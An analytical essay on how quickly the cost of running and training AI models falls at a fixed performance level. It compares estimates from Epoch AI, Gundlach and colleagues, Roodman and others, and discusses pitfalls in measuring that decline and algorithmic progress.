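Developers can raise a model's score by training it on leaked test questions or on material that resembles the test. A small, cheap model may reach the threshold this way without being as useful as the older model it appears to match. The measured price decline is then too fast, but its rate stays steady unless developers start doing this more, in which case the series shows an acceleration that customers with other tasks don't experience. Epoch AI thinks that using knowledge of the tests in training has become more common since 2024, which would exaggerate the decline in the later part of both series.

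### Prices per token and prices paid

Price per token measures cost well only if models use similar numbers of tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total cost was 38% higher, so it must have used about seven times as many tokens, weighted by price. A running minimum of token prices would count such a model as a large price drop.

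Token prices can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December 2025. The number of tokens fell more than eightfold, but the cost fell only roughly threefold because each token had become almost three times as expensive. A series of token prices would therefore have shown no progress, even though the same score had become cheaper to achieve.

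Epoch AI avoided the worst of this problem in its 2025 table by leaving out reasoning models. When it compared token prices with the full cost of running a test for six of its trends, the largest gap was between 400x and 200x per year, which is modest on a log scale. But once reasoning models become the cheapest way to reach a score, a series without them flattens and seems to show a slowdown.

List prices can also differ from what customers pay. Epoch AI blended input and output prices by assuming three input tokens for every output token. It used the developer's own price if there was one and the median across providers otherwise. A customer who shops around may pay less than the median, and one who sends short prompts and receives long answers will pay more than the blended price. Gundlach and colleagues instead used the cheapest provider's price, but deleted prices of zero, which they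 believe were mostly promotions. If discounts deepen over time, list prices understate the decline. When a promotion starts or ends, the customers who receive it see what looks like a level shift, but the list price may not change.

Few customers switch to the cheapest model each time a new one appears, as Pplware notes. The prices they pay fall later than the running minimum, in steps that depend on when they switch.

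### What a better series would record

A series for break tests would record the lowest available cost on a fixed date each month, even if nothing had changed, and would show a rise when the cheapest model left the market. It would use the same rule for adding models throughout and date each price from when customers could first pay it. For every model, including reasoning models, it would include the number of tokens used, the price of each type of token, and the score with its standard error. Zou found that the number of reasoning tokens can vary by a factor of up to 9.7 when the same model answers the same question again, so each cost should be an average over several runs. Some of the test questions should stay secret so that developers cannot train their models to answer them.

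It would also help to replace the strict threshold. Gundlach and colleagues fit the price of running a test to both the score and the date, so a model just below a threshold still counts. Their equation needs one more term to test for a change in slope at date c:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t + β₃(t − c)₊,

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the last term is zero before c. If β₃ differs significantly from zero, the rate changed.

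This uses far more data than a running minimum. For GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues had 138 prices for 93 models. But prices for the same model are not independent, because a model that is unusually cheap for its score tends to stay that way. Treating them as independent leads to underestimating the uncertainty and finding too many breaks. Grouping the errors by model corrects for this. The equation also assumes that a better score raises the price by the same proportion at every date. If high scores get cheaper faster than low ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found, each range of scores needs a separate slope. Otherwise, a change in the mix of models can look like a change in the rate.

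## The measured cost of running AI at a fixed performance level

The rate of 13x per year comes from *The plunging price of thought*, a report by Roodman and Luke Emberson. They used five tests covering mathematics, PhD-level science and games of skill such as chess. For each test, they calculated each model's cost per question, then found the cheapest model that reached a given score at each date.

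Across the five tests, the cost of a given score fell 47% per quarter. Roodman and Bye report that it fell 39–43% per quarter for games (7–10x per year) and 50–52% for mathematics (16–19x per year). After three years, the company's $10 request would cost 2.7 cents at the slowest of these rates and 0.15 cents at the fastest.

According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI has tracked these costs only since 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years from that trend and outside research. The claim of a steady five-year decline is therefore based on about three years of consistent measurement.

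Roodman and Bye's main example is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, 725 times less. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, which makes the interval just under 18 months. But the model table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates o3 to 16 April 2025. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model, on 31 January, so the January date may come from confusing the two models. Using the April date shortens the interval to about 15 months and raises the implied rate of cost decline from roughly 85x to 180x per year.

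Part of the fall probably came from a price cut on a model already on sale. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI cut Luna's price that summer from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, and output tokens cost five to six times as much as input tokens. At the original price, 0.04 cents would buy at most 80 output tokens, which is very few for a PhD-level question, so the example probably uses the reduced price. Without the cut, the fall would have been about 145-fold.

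### Slower declines for older performance levels

For a forecaster, the most important result is that costs fall more slowly as a performance level ages, from 66% per quarter for a new level to 32% two years later. The pattern is pronounced in three of the five tests, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, so it may not apply to every kind of task.

Suppose the log slope changes linearly with age from the first rate to the second. At age a, in years, cost is then falling at a log rate of 4.32 − 1.39a per year, and the logarithm of the total factor by which it has fallen is 4.32a − 0.69a².

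| Age of level | Fall per quarter at that age | Total fall so far | Total if the first rate continued | Total at a constant 13x per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 66% | none | none | none |
| 6 months | 60% | 7-fold | 9-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 year | 52% | 37-fold | 75-fold | 13-fold |
| 18 months | 43% | 140-fold | 650-fold | 47-fold |
| 2 years | 32% | 350-fold | 5,600-fold | 170-fold |

An analyst who extended the first rate for two years would overestimate the fall in cost by a factor of 16. Using the average rate of 13x would underestimate the fall by half, because a performance level that AI has only recently reached gets cheaper faster than the average.

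If the rate then stays at 32% per quarter, a $10 request at a new performance level would cost 0.6 cents after three years, close to the half cent that a 13x yearly price drop implies. The same request at a level already two years old would cost 9.6 cents. The company therefore needs to know how long ago a model first became good enough for its service.

The fall in cost can slow at every performance level while the average rate across levels stays constant. Suppose that a new level appears every six months and researchers follow each one for three years. At any date they have seven levels, aged from zero to three years. With the rates above, the average log slope is 2.53 per year, or 12.6x, close to the measured 13x. Six months later, the oldest level has dropped out and a new one has joined. Most of the other six have slowed, but the seven levels again range in age from zero to three years,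 so the average is the same.

This steadiness depends on models continuing to reach new performance levels. If none did for a year and the researchers kept tracking the same seven levels, the average would drop to 6.3x per year, even though every level had followed its usual path. An analyst might then mistake a slowdown in capability improvement for a structural break in the price of AI.

The GPT-3 price series from the previous section allows a rough check of this pattern at an earlier performance level. Epoch AI's prices for matching GPT-3 on MMLU fell 300-fold between November 2021 and December 2023, close to the 350-fold in the illustration, and then 3.5-fold per year. But in the first nine months the price fell only threefold, compared with 19-fold in the illustration. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an analysis for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that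 GPT-3 was the only model at that level when it went on general sale. OpenAI therefore had little competition at first, so the slow start fits Roodman and Bye's suggestion that competition causes the fast early decline.

Some of the slowing could also come from how researchers construct the series. When a level is new, the only model that reaches it is often an expensive flagship. The minimum price then drops quickly as more models qualify, for the statistical reason given in the previous section. The order of releases matters too. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) points out that OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini together, and that if o1-preview had come out a day earlier, one of the paper's cost series would have started with a huge one-day fall. Customers would have paid less from the second day, but the drop would have reflected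 OpenAI's launch schedule rather than a day of technical progress.

### Estimating the rate by regression

Gundlach and colleagues used the equation at the end of the previous section, without its break term, instead of following each performance level separately. The coefficient on the date gives the rate at which price falls for a model with a given score.

The main estimates use only "frontier" models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The three tests were GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (in which models fix problems in real software), and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition.

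| Test | Frontier models | 90% interval | Frontier models, open-weight only | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x per year | 2.4x to 11.5x | 4.6x | 3.8x |
| Mock AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 4.7x | 7.0x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | not enough data | 1.6x |

A factor below 1 means that the price rose, so the 13 frontier data points for software are consistent with no decline at all.

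Prices fall more slowly when all models are included than when only frontier models are. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to developers who aim for speed or other abilities instead of a low price on these tests. The rule for selecting frontier models probably also contributes. It makes the fitted decline steeper because an early model can enter the sample even if it is poor value, since few models came before it, while a later model enters only if it improves on every earlier one. Customers who always buy the best value benefit from the frontier rate, but a company that stays with one developer may see a rate closer to the one for all models.

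### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Gundlach and colleagues then used open-weight models to separate the causes of the price decline. Anyone can download such a model and sell access to it, so sellers compete on price and cannot charge much more than the computation costs. The price of open models should therefore mostly reflect technology. Dividing the rate at which that price falls by the improvement in hardware leaves algorithmic progress. Dividing the rate for closed models by the rate for open ones estimates the effect of competition on margins.

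The table shows these steps applied to the published rates for frontier models, and compares all of these models with the open ones. Multiplying the three factors gives the total.

| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total decline | 5.3x per year | 11.7x per year |
| Competition | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Hardware | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2x | 3.3x |

On the log scale, algorithmic progress accounts for 70% of the cost decline in science and 48% in mathematics. The 90% intervals for algorithmic progress are wide, from about 1.5x to 7x in science and 1.4x to 8x in mathematics. The competition factor for GPQA Diamond could easily be noise.

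The hardware factor needs a small correction. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. The title of the source they cite refers to 30% more performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Using that factor would raise the estimate of algorithmic progress to about 3.6x. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, which would lower the estimate to 3.1x.

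Some of these causes may end sooner than others. Competition can reduce margins only until sellers stop making money. If competition stopped contributing in mathematics while the other two factors continued, the decline would slow from 11.7x to 4.7x per year. Appenzeller describes a similar limit on technical improvements. Developers were moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers to run models, which at least quadruples performance, but they can't shorten the numbers much further.

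Algorithmic progress may also reach a limit at each performance level. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's analysis of the inference cost burden suggests that models below some size probably can't have strong general abilities, however well developers distil them. Such a limit would slow the decline in cost at old performance levels while new ones could still get much cheaper.

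In Gundlach and colleagues' data, cost fell 31x per year in the highest score band and 1.7x in the lowest. The age of each performance level may partly explain this gap. Models first reached the highest scores during the period studied, and in the illustration above, cost falls 37-fold in a level's first year. Models had reached the lowest scores well before the data began in April 2024. But 1.7x is slower even than the 4.7x that Roodman and Bye report after two years, so age alone doesn't explain the lowest band. Prices there may have been approaching the least that anyone would charge for a model.

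Competition also explains some of the gap. In the 40% to 60% band, the price of closed models dropped suddenly, but the price of open models did not. An earlier version of the analysis, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, found that open models' prices fell at more even rates across quality levels, as we would expect if shrinking margins caused most of the difference. However, in the 2026 revision the price of the better open models still falls faster, which suggests a technical cause as well.

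### Why published rates range from 3x to 900x

In one of the first estimates, from November 2024, Appenzeller found that the lowest price for a score of 42% on MMLU had fallen from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens in three years, or 10x per year. For a score of 83%, it had fallen 62-fold since GPT-4's release in March 2023, or about 12x per year. Appenzeller looked only at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta Llama models, and so may have missed cheaper ones.

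Four months later, Epoch AI published its range of 9x to 900x per year. The fastest decline in its price table is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 that December. A line fitted to the four prices in that series gives a rate of about 900x per year. Near the slow end, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU fell 29-fold over 19 months, based on six prices. No price in the table fell 900-fold, so a forecaster who quotes the upper figure is assuming that the fastest seven-month decline would continue at the same rate for another five months.

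Epoch AI also set each threshold at the score of a well-known model, usually one that was expensive at release. Each series therefore starts at a high price and includes the period when the price premium for a new capability disappears.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's. They counted the tokens each model used, their data started in April 2024, missing the industry's earliest years, and they had nearly ten times as many models per test. Counting tokens probably explains little of the gap, since Epoch AI's own comparison of token prices with full costs lowered one rate only from 400x to 200x. The starting date doesn't convincingly explain it either, because Epoch AI found the fastest declines in 2024. The age of the performance levels and the number of models are more likely explanations, since a regression over many models depends less on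 a few cheap releases.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measures the expected cost of a correct answer, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability of success. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs 25 cents per correct answer. For each problem, the paper takes the cheapest option, which may be hiring a human expert, and then averages these costs across the test. According to Gundlach and colleagues, between May 2024 and February 2025 this average fell by 24.5x per year on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 3.2x per year on the harder AIME.

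The expert's fee helps explain why the AIME figure is so low. Suppose that models solve 80% of the problems for almost nothing and an expert solves the rest for $15 each. The average cost is then about $3 per problem, and cutting the models' prices barely lowers it unless they also solve more of the problems. On a hard test, Erol and colleagues' measure therefore tracks capability more than price, and it is a poor guide to how fast an existing ability gets cheaper.

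*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* used WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which models write code and revise it after feedback. Performance at GPT-4's level cost about 60 cents per task with the original GPT-4 and 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3 70B, a fall of about 430-fold. The halving rate in the title depends heavily on the type of regression, as the analysis shows by fitting three lines to the results of each of two coding tests.

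| Regression | WeirdML | Aider Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises errors in log cost (ordinary) | 33x per year | 31x per year |
| Minimises errors in both | 65x | 365x |
| Minimises errors in date | 146x | 3,200x |

The lines differ because the points scatter. The slope from the first row divided by the slope from the last equals R², the share of variation that the line explains, which is about 0.70 for WeirdML and 0.42 for Aider Polyglot. Ordinary regression is the right choice for predicting cost from a date, because it minimises the error in the predicted cost. With that method, the rates from the two tests agree closely, although Aider Polyglot's history covers only about a year.

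The ordinary rates of just over 30x are still well above 13x. The age of the levels could account for much of the difference. The WeirdML data cover two years, so none of the levels is old, and in the illustration a level's cost falls 37-fold in its first year and at an average of 19x per year over its first two. Coding costs may also fall faster than most.

| Source | Period | Unit of cost | Decline per year |
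|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | 2021–2024 | token | 10x |
| Epoch AI | 2021–early 2025 | token | 9x to 900x |
| Erol and colleagues | May 2024–Feb 2025 | correct answer | 3.2x and 24.5x |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | mid-2023–mid-2025 | coding task | about 33x (ordinary regression) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | run of a test | 5x to 10x |
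| Roodman | 2023–2026 | question | 13x |

### Whether the decline has sped up or slowed

These estimates are not evidence of any change in how fast prices fall, because the methods changed each time. In order of publication, they seem to show prices falling increasingly fast until early 2025, then more slowly, then slightly faster again. A fair comparison would need to use the same method and measure each performance level the same length of time after AI first reached it.

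Epoch AI's price table allows one such comparison. For four tests, it tracks the price of reaching GPT-4's score, set in March or June 2023, and the higher score GPT-4 Turbo set that November. The table below shows how far the price of each score fell in its first year. Chatbot Arena is a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

| Test | GPT-4's score | GPT-4 Turbo's score |
|---|---|---|
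| MMLU | 2.5-fold | 4.3-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 75-fold | 6.8-fold |
| MATH, hardest problems | 290-fold | 115-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | 6.3-fold | 115-fold |
| Geometric mean | 24-fold | 25-fold |

The averages are almost identical, although most of the second group's first year fell in 2024, when Epoch AI found that prices were dropping faster. This suggests that some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 came from the arrival of new performance levels. But the close match is partly luck, because Claude 3 Haiku came out ten days before the end of the first year for GPT-4's GPQA score, and without it the average for GPT-4's scores would be 13-fold. The two periods also overlap by several months, and the second group of scores is harder to reach. Eight figures that range from 2.5 to 290 are too few and too varied to detect a moderate change in the rate.

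*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports an acceleration, with a structural break in May 2024. The Chow test gives an F of 5.74, and a value that high would occur by chance only 0.5% of the time if the date had been chosen in advance. But the paper tested many dates and kept the one with the highest F. Andrews's 5% critical value for such a search, with two coefficients, is about 5.9, so the break is not significant at that level. The test also pooled the prices of 60 models of very different quality. Several cheap models, including GPT-4o mini, came out around May 2024, and they would lower the pooled prices even if the cost of every performance level had kept falling at its old rate.

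The same analysis includes a productivity index that rose fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% over the following year. Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless found prices falling quickly in data that run to November 2025. The two results can differ because the index compares every model with the one that offers the most quality points per dollar. A model that scores half as much as another at a tenth of the price therefore counts as five times better. In March 2026, only two of 318 models offered the most points per dollar, and both cost one cent per million tokens. A large fall in the price of difficult work leaves the index unchanged unless that work becomes cheaper per point than these two models.

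Faster progress in capabilities could temporarily raise the average rate of price decline. When new performance levels start to arrive more often, recently reached levels, whose prices fall fast, make up a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. An analyst can check for this effect by comparing levels at the same age, as in the table above.

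The newest prices show fast declines at some performance levels. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and that of its mid-tier model, GPT-5.6 Terra, by 20%, but didn't change the price of its best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, nearly a sevenfold fall. A decline of 66% per quarter would take a little over five months to produce that fall. It probably happened faster here, since Tom's Hardware still listed GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's leading model in September. However, this is one pair of models from one developer, and a single new release often implies a rate of decline far above the average.

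The evidence for slowing with age is therefore better than the evidence for a change by calendar date. However, the matched comparison is too imprecise to rule out a calendar-date change, and all these records are short.

### Training on the tests

Emberson and Roodman use the term "benchmark-maxxing" for training models towards the tests. According to Hindustan Times, this practice cannot explain the whole decline in prices. The WeirdML result supports this, because prices also fell quickly on tasks that its creators designed to be unusual.

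Even so, the true rate for ordinary work may be lower. According to Epoch AI's February 2026 analysis, distilled models seem more brittle than their scores suggest and do disproportionately well on tests. Epoch AI puts the overall decline at very roughly 5–10x per year. In Emberson and Roodman's tests, cost fell more slowly on games than on mathematics, perhaps because developers have strong commercial reasons to train models on mathematics and fewer reasons to train them on chess puzzles. If training for the tests caused the whole difference, 7–10x per year would be closer to the general rate. But mathematical ability may have become cheaper faster, and the five tests can't separate these explanations.

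### Prices below cost

A commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary objected that AI companies lose money, so falling prices may partly reflect subsidies from investors. Futurism's *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* makes a similar argument and predicts that customers will pay more.

As with the shrinking margins described earlier, a subsidy speeds up the fall in price only while it grows. Suppose a seller charged twice its cost at the start and half its cost three years later. That change alone would lower the price fourfold. At 13x per year, the price falls about 2,200-fold over three years, so the seller's cost would still have fallen about 550-fold, or 8.2x per year. A growing subsidy could explain part of the measured rate but not most of it, unless prices had moved much further below cost.

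Prices for the best-value open-weight models fell about 4.6x per year. Many small companies sell access to these models and cannot all lose money for years, so the decline does not depend on subsidies from the largest developers. Futurism's main example also concerns flat-rate subscriptions, which Anthropic stopped applying to some heavy users. The studies above use developers' per-token prices, which may be subsidized much less.

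### From test questions to finished work

Another commenter on the summary argued that the cost of answering a test question leaves out much of what companies pay for, because useful work may also require several attempts, other software, automatic checks and a person to approve the result. The commenter expected the cost of a completed task to fall much more slowly than 13x per year.

Erol and colleagues' measure includes the cost of repeated attempts but leaves out the cost of recognising a correct answer. In practice, a person may have to check each answer, and the reviewer's pay is then like the fixed costs described earlier. If the company pays $10 for AI and $2 for a reviewer on each request, and the AI gets 13x cheaper each year, the total falls from $12 to $2.77 in the first year but only to $2.06 in the second. Better models might need less checking, which would lower the reviewer's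 pay, but a cost series based on test questions does not measure that saving.

The best direct evidence on realistic work is limited. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for SWE-bench Verified is close to their estimate for science questions, but its interval is too wide to confirm a decline. Coding costs on WeirdML, which include several rounds of feedback, fell quickly, but they include no human review because a program scores the tasks.

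Customers also rarely keep buying the same quality. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, find that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold and that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Switching from a closed model to an equally good open one would save a company as much as waiting 11 months while prices fall 13x per year. But many companies use falling prices to buy better models, according to a passage from the study quoted in the German newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The average price they pay per token has stayed fairly stable. Forecasting a company's AI bill therefore requires an assumption about which models it will choose as well as a rate of cost decline.

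## The measured cost of training AI to a fixed performance level

The cost of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses multiplied by the price per operation. Studies of training usually track only the number of operations needed to reach a fixed score. Algorithmic progress lowers that number through better model designs, training procedures and data, while chip prices and profit margins don't affect it.

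The dollar cost of training can fall much faster than the computation required. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the computation needed to match ResNet-50, an image-recognition model from 2015, had fallen about tenfold. In a contest that began in 2017, entrants cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, within about a year. They benefited from better algorithms, but also from newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip.

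### Retraining old and new models

The direct method is to train old and new models to the same score and compare the computation each needed. Hernandez and Brown used the score of AlexNet, a 2012 model whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test. They calculated each later model's training computation by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images the model processed before matching AlexNet.

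EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. It processed 22 times fewer images and used half as many operations on each. The computation required therefore halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7x per year. The decline came in steps, like the price declines described earlier. In 2014, the best model was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet, and no model beat it until 2017.

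The result depends on details of the training. AlexNet was trained on 90 passes through the images, but stopping after 62 would have lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The gain would be 30-fold if measured against that shorter run. Hernandez and Brown also adjusted how quickly the learning rate fell during the newer models' training, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

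The measured rate also depends on the target score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the threshold method at several levels of accuracy, counting only a model's first guess. The computation needed halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months at 84% and every 0.67 months at 88%. The last figure implies a decline of about 250,000x per year, which is not a sound basis for extrapolation. It is so high because early methods would need enormous amounts of computation to reach the best recent scores, if they could reach them at all.

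### Fitting an equation to published models

The alternative is to collect results for many published models and estimate how performance depends on scale and date. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used an equation that can be written as

L = A / (N e^(at))^α + B / (D e^(bt))^β,

where L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the date in years. The fit determines the other values. Better methods act as if the model grew by a factor of e^a each year and its training data by e^b. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the computation needed for a fixed loss falls at a log rate of a + b and halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for image recognition is similar but uses computation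 in place of model size.

The effects of date and scale are hard to separate because developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time. Suppose that scores rise 10 points a year while computation grows tenfold a year. The extra computation might account for all 10 points, or for only five, with better methods accounting for the rest. If every model lay exactly on the trend, both explanations would fit perfectly. Distinguishing them requires models that used unusually large or small amounts of computation for their date.

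### Three estimates and one test for a change

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computation needed for image recognition halved every nine months. The 95% interval, 4 to 25 months, includes the earlier estimate of 16 months. They assumed a constant rate because they had too few models, especially from the early years, to estimate a separate rate for each period. They warn against concluding that the pace was constant.

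Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance level halved every 8.4 months. They tried about 90 versions of their equation. Some let the exponents α and β change over time, so that better methods could change how much models gain from scale. Those versions predicted new data almost as well as the preferred one, so we can't tell from the data whether better methods had this effect.

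They then tested for a change in the rate at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after each of these dates, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Ho and colleagues saw no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration and said their test could have missed a smaller one. Picking the most striking of five dates also raises the chance of a false alarm, as in the searches for an unknown break date described earlier.

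| Study | Task | Halving time | 95% interval | Factor per year | Test for a change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images | 16 months | not given | 1.7x | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images | 9 months | 4 to 25 months | 2.5x | none, constant rate assumed |
| Ho and colleagues | Language | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 2.7x | five cutoff years, inconclusive |

The interval for language models equals 1.8x to 6.3x per year. Over three years, that is anywhere from a 6-fold to a 260-fold fall in computation, so even a large change in the rate could have gone unnoticed.

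### Gains that grow with scale

At Ho and colleagues' rate, better methods improved efficiency about 22,000-fold in roughly a decade. They were cautious about this figure because no pair of models in their data showed such a gain, and because some improvements might work only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations responsible. (Hans Gundlach also led *The Price of Progress*, the study of running costs discussed earlier.)

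They began with ablation experiments, in which they changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Because the savings overlapped, the tested improvements together made the modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, rather than the 21.7 times that multiplying the individual gains would give. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and models that activate only some of their parameters at a time brings the total to 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

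Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The part of the loss that training can remove shrank in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.089) for transformers with 2017-style components, where C is training computation. To match a transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM therefore needs more computation by a factor proportional to

C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) = C^0.33.

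Every tenfold increase in computation roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. Later improvements to the transformer barely changed its exponent, so their benefit is about the same at every scale.

A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data produced a second gain that grows with scale. DeepMind researchers published this "Chinchilla" rule in 2022, correcting earlier advice from OpenAI that had favoured larger models.

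Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the training budgets of 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 in the gain since 2012 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, a factor of 3.7 to the Chinchilla rule and a factor of 2.6 to improvements that don't depend on scale. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1x per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes larger figures from the same study, 6,930-fold in total and 2,700-fold from scale-dependent changes, but the remainder is again 2.6-fold.

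These totals are uncertain because the extrapolation covers a roughly 100,000-fold increase in computation. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The gap could easily be wrong by that much, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time learning how to scale LSTMs. Even so, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout this range.

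The two studies also differ on how smooth progress has been. Ho and colleagues attribute most of the gain to steady improvement. They estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the total gain, measured on a log scale, to the transformer, which in their account became more valuable as developers spent more on training.

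### If computation stops growing

Gundlach and colleagues assume that the computation used for notable models grew 4.1x per year. That growth would multiply the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6x, every year without any new ideas. If growth in computation slowed to 2x per year, the advantage would grow 1.3x per year. If computation stopped growing, the advantage would stay the same.

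A cut in spending could therefore sharply slow measured algorithmic progress, even if researchers kept finding improvements as often as before. The slowdown would look like a structural break on a chart against time, as a slowdown in production does under the experience curve.

The size of the slowdown depends on which gains would continue. The table compares four rates.

| Gains included | Decline in computation per year | Fall over three years |
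|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' estimate, as scale grows | 2.7x | 19-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, as scale grows | 2.1x | 9-fold |
| All gains at small scale (76-fold since 2012) | 1.5x | 3-fold |
| Only gains independent of scale (2.6-fold since 2012) | 1.09x | 1.3-fold |

The last row is probably too pessimistic as a forecast for constant computation. It excludes all of the transformer's benefit, even though transformers beat LSTMs several-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest experiments. It also leaves out better data, which they did not test. A new design as important as the transformer could still produce a large one-off saving at constant scale.

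Scale-dependent gains also matter less for fixed performance levels than the total suggests. When developers replaced LSTMs with transformers, the computation needed to reach any given loss fell once, by an amount that depended on that loss. The advantage kept growing afterwards only because developers trained to lower losses, where LSTMs were even less efficient relative to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency advantage of a series of recent models grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer.

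A developer who wants to reproduce an old transformer more cheaply therefore can't count on the 2.7x rate. But the cost of reproducing GPT-2, which was already a transformer, has fallen much faster than the lowest rates in the table imply. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or 2.5x per year, and attribute this to algorithmic progress. Karpathy's 600-fold cost reduction over the same period includes cheaper computation. If computation became 1.4x cheaper each year, as the study of running costs assumed, the remaining reduction is about 57-fold, or 1.8x per year.

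GPT-2 may be an unusually favourable case because enthusiasts compete to train small models of its kind as quickly as possible. Still, its example suggests that researchers can keep making small training runs more efficient when they choose to. Cunningham and colleagues likewise argue that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to train at large scale. If the computation available for training stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs.

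They also describe an extreme case in which this redirection fails. In their formula, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until T grows. The GPT-2 results are evidence against a limit this strict, at least at small scale.

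Progress also depends on the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown 2x to 3x per year, and note that other industries needed ever more research to sustain a steady rate of improvement. If hiring slowed, algorithmic progress might slow too, even if computation kept growing. AI systems that do research could offset that slowdown. By a rough calculation, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index has recently increased AI research productivity by at most 9%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would need a 15% increase per point to keep accelerating without more people or computation, but they expect the effect to strengthen as models improve.

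### Catching up with a known level

The estimates for language models so far cover only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, and they can save computation through distillation from a stronger model. Both methods make it easier to match a performance level that someone else has already reached.

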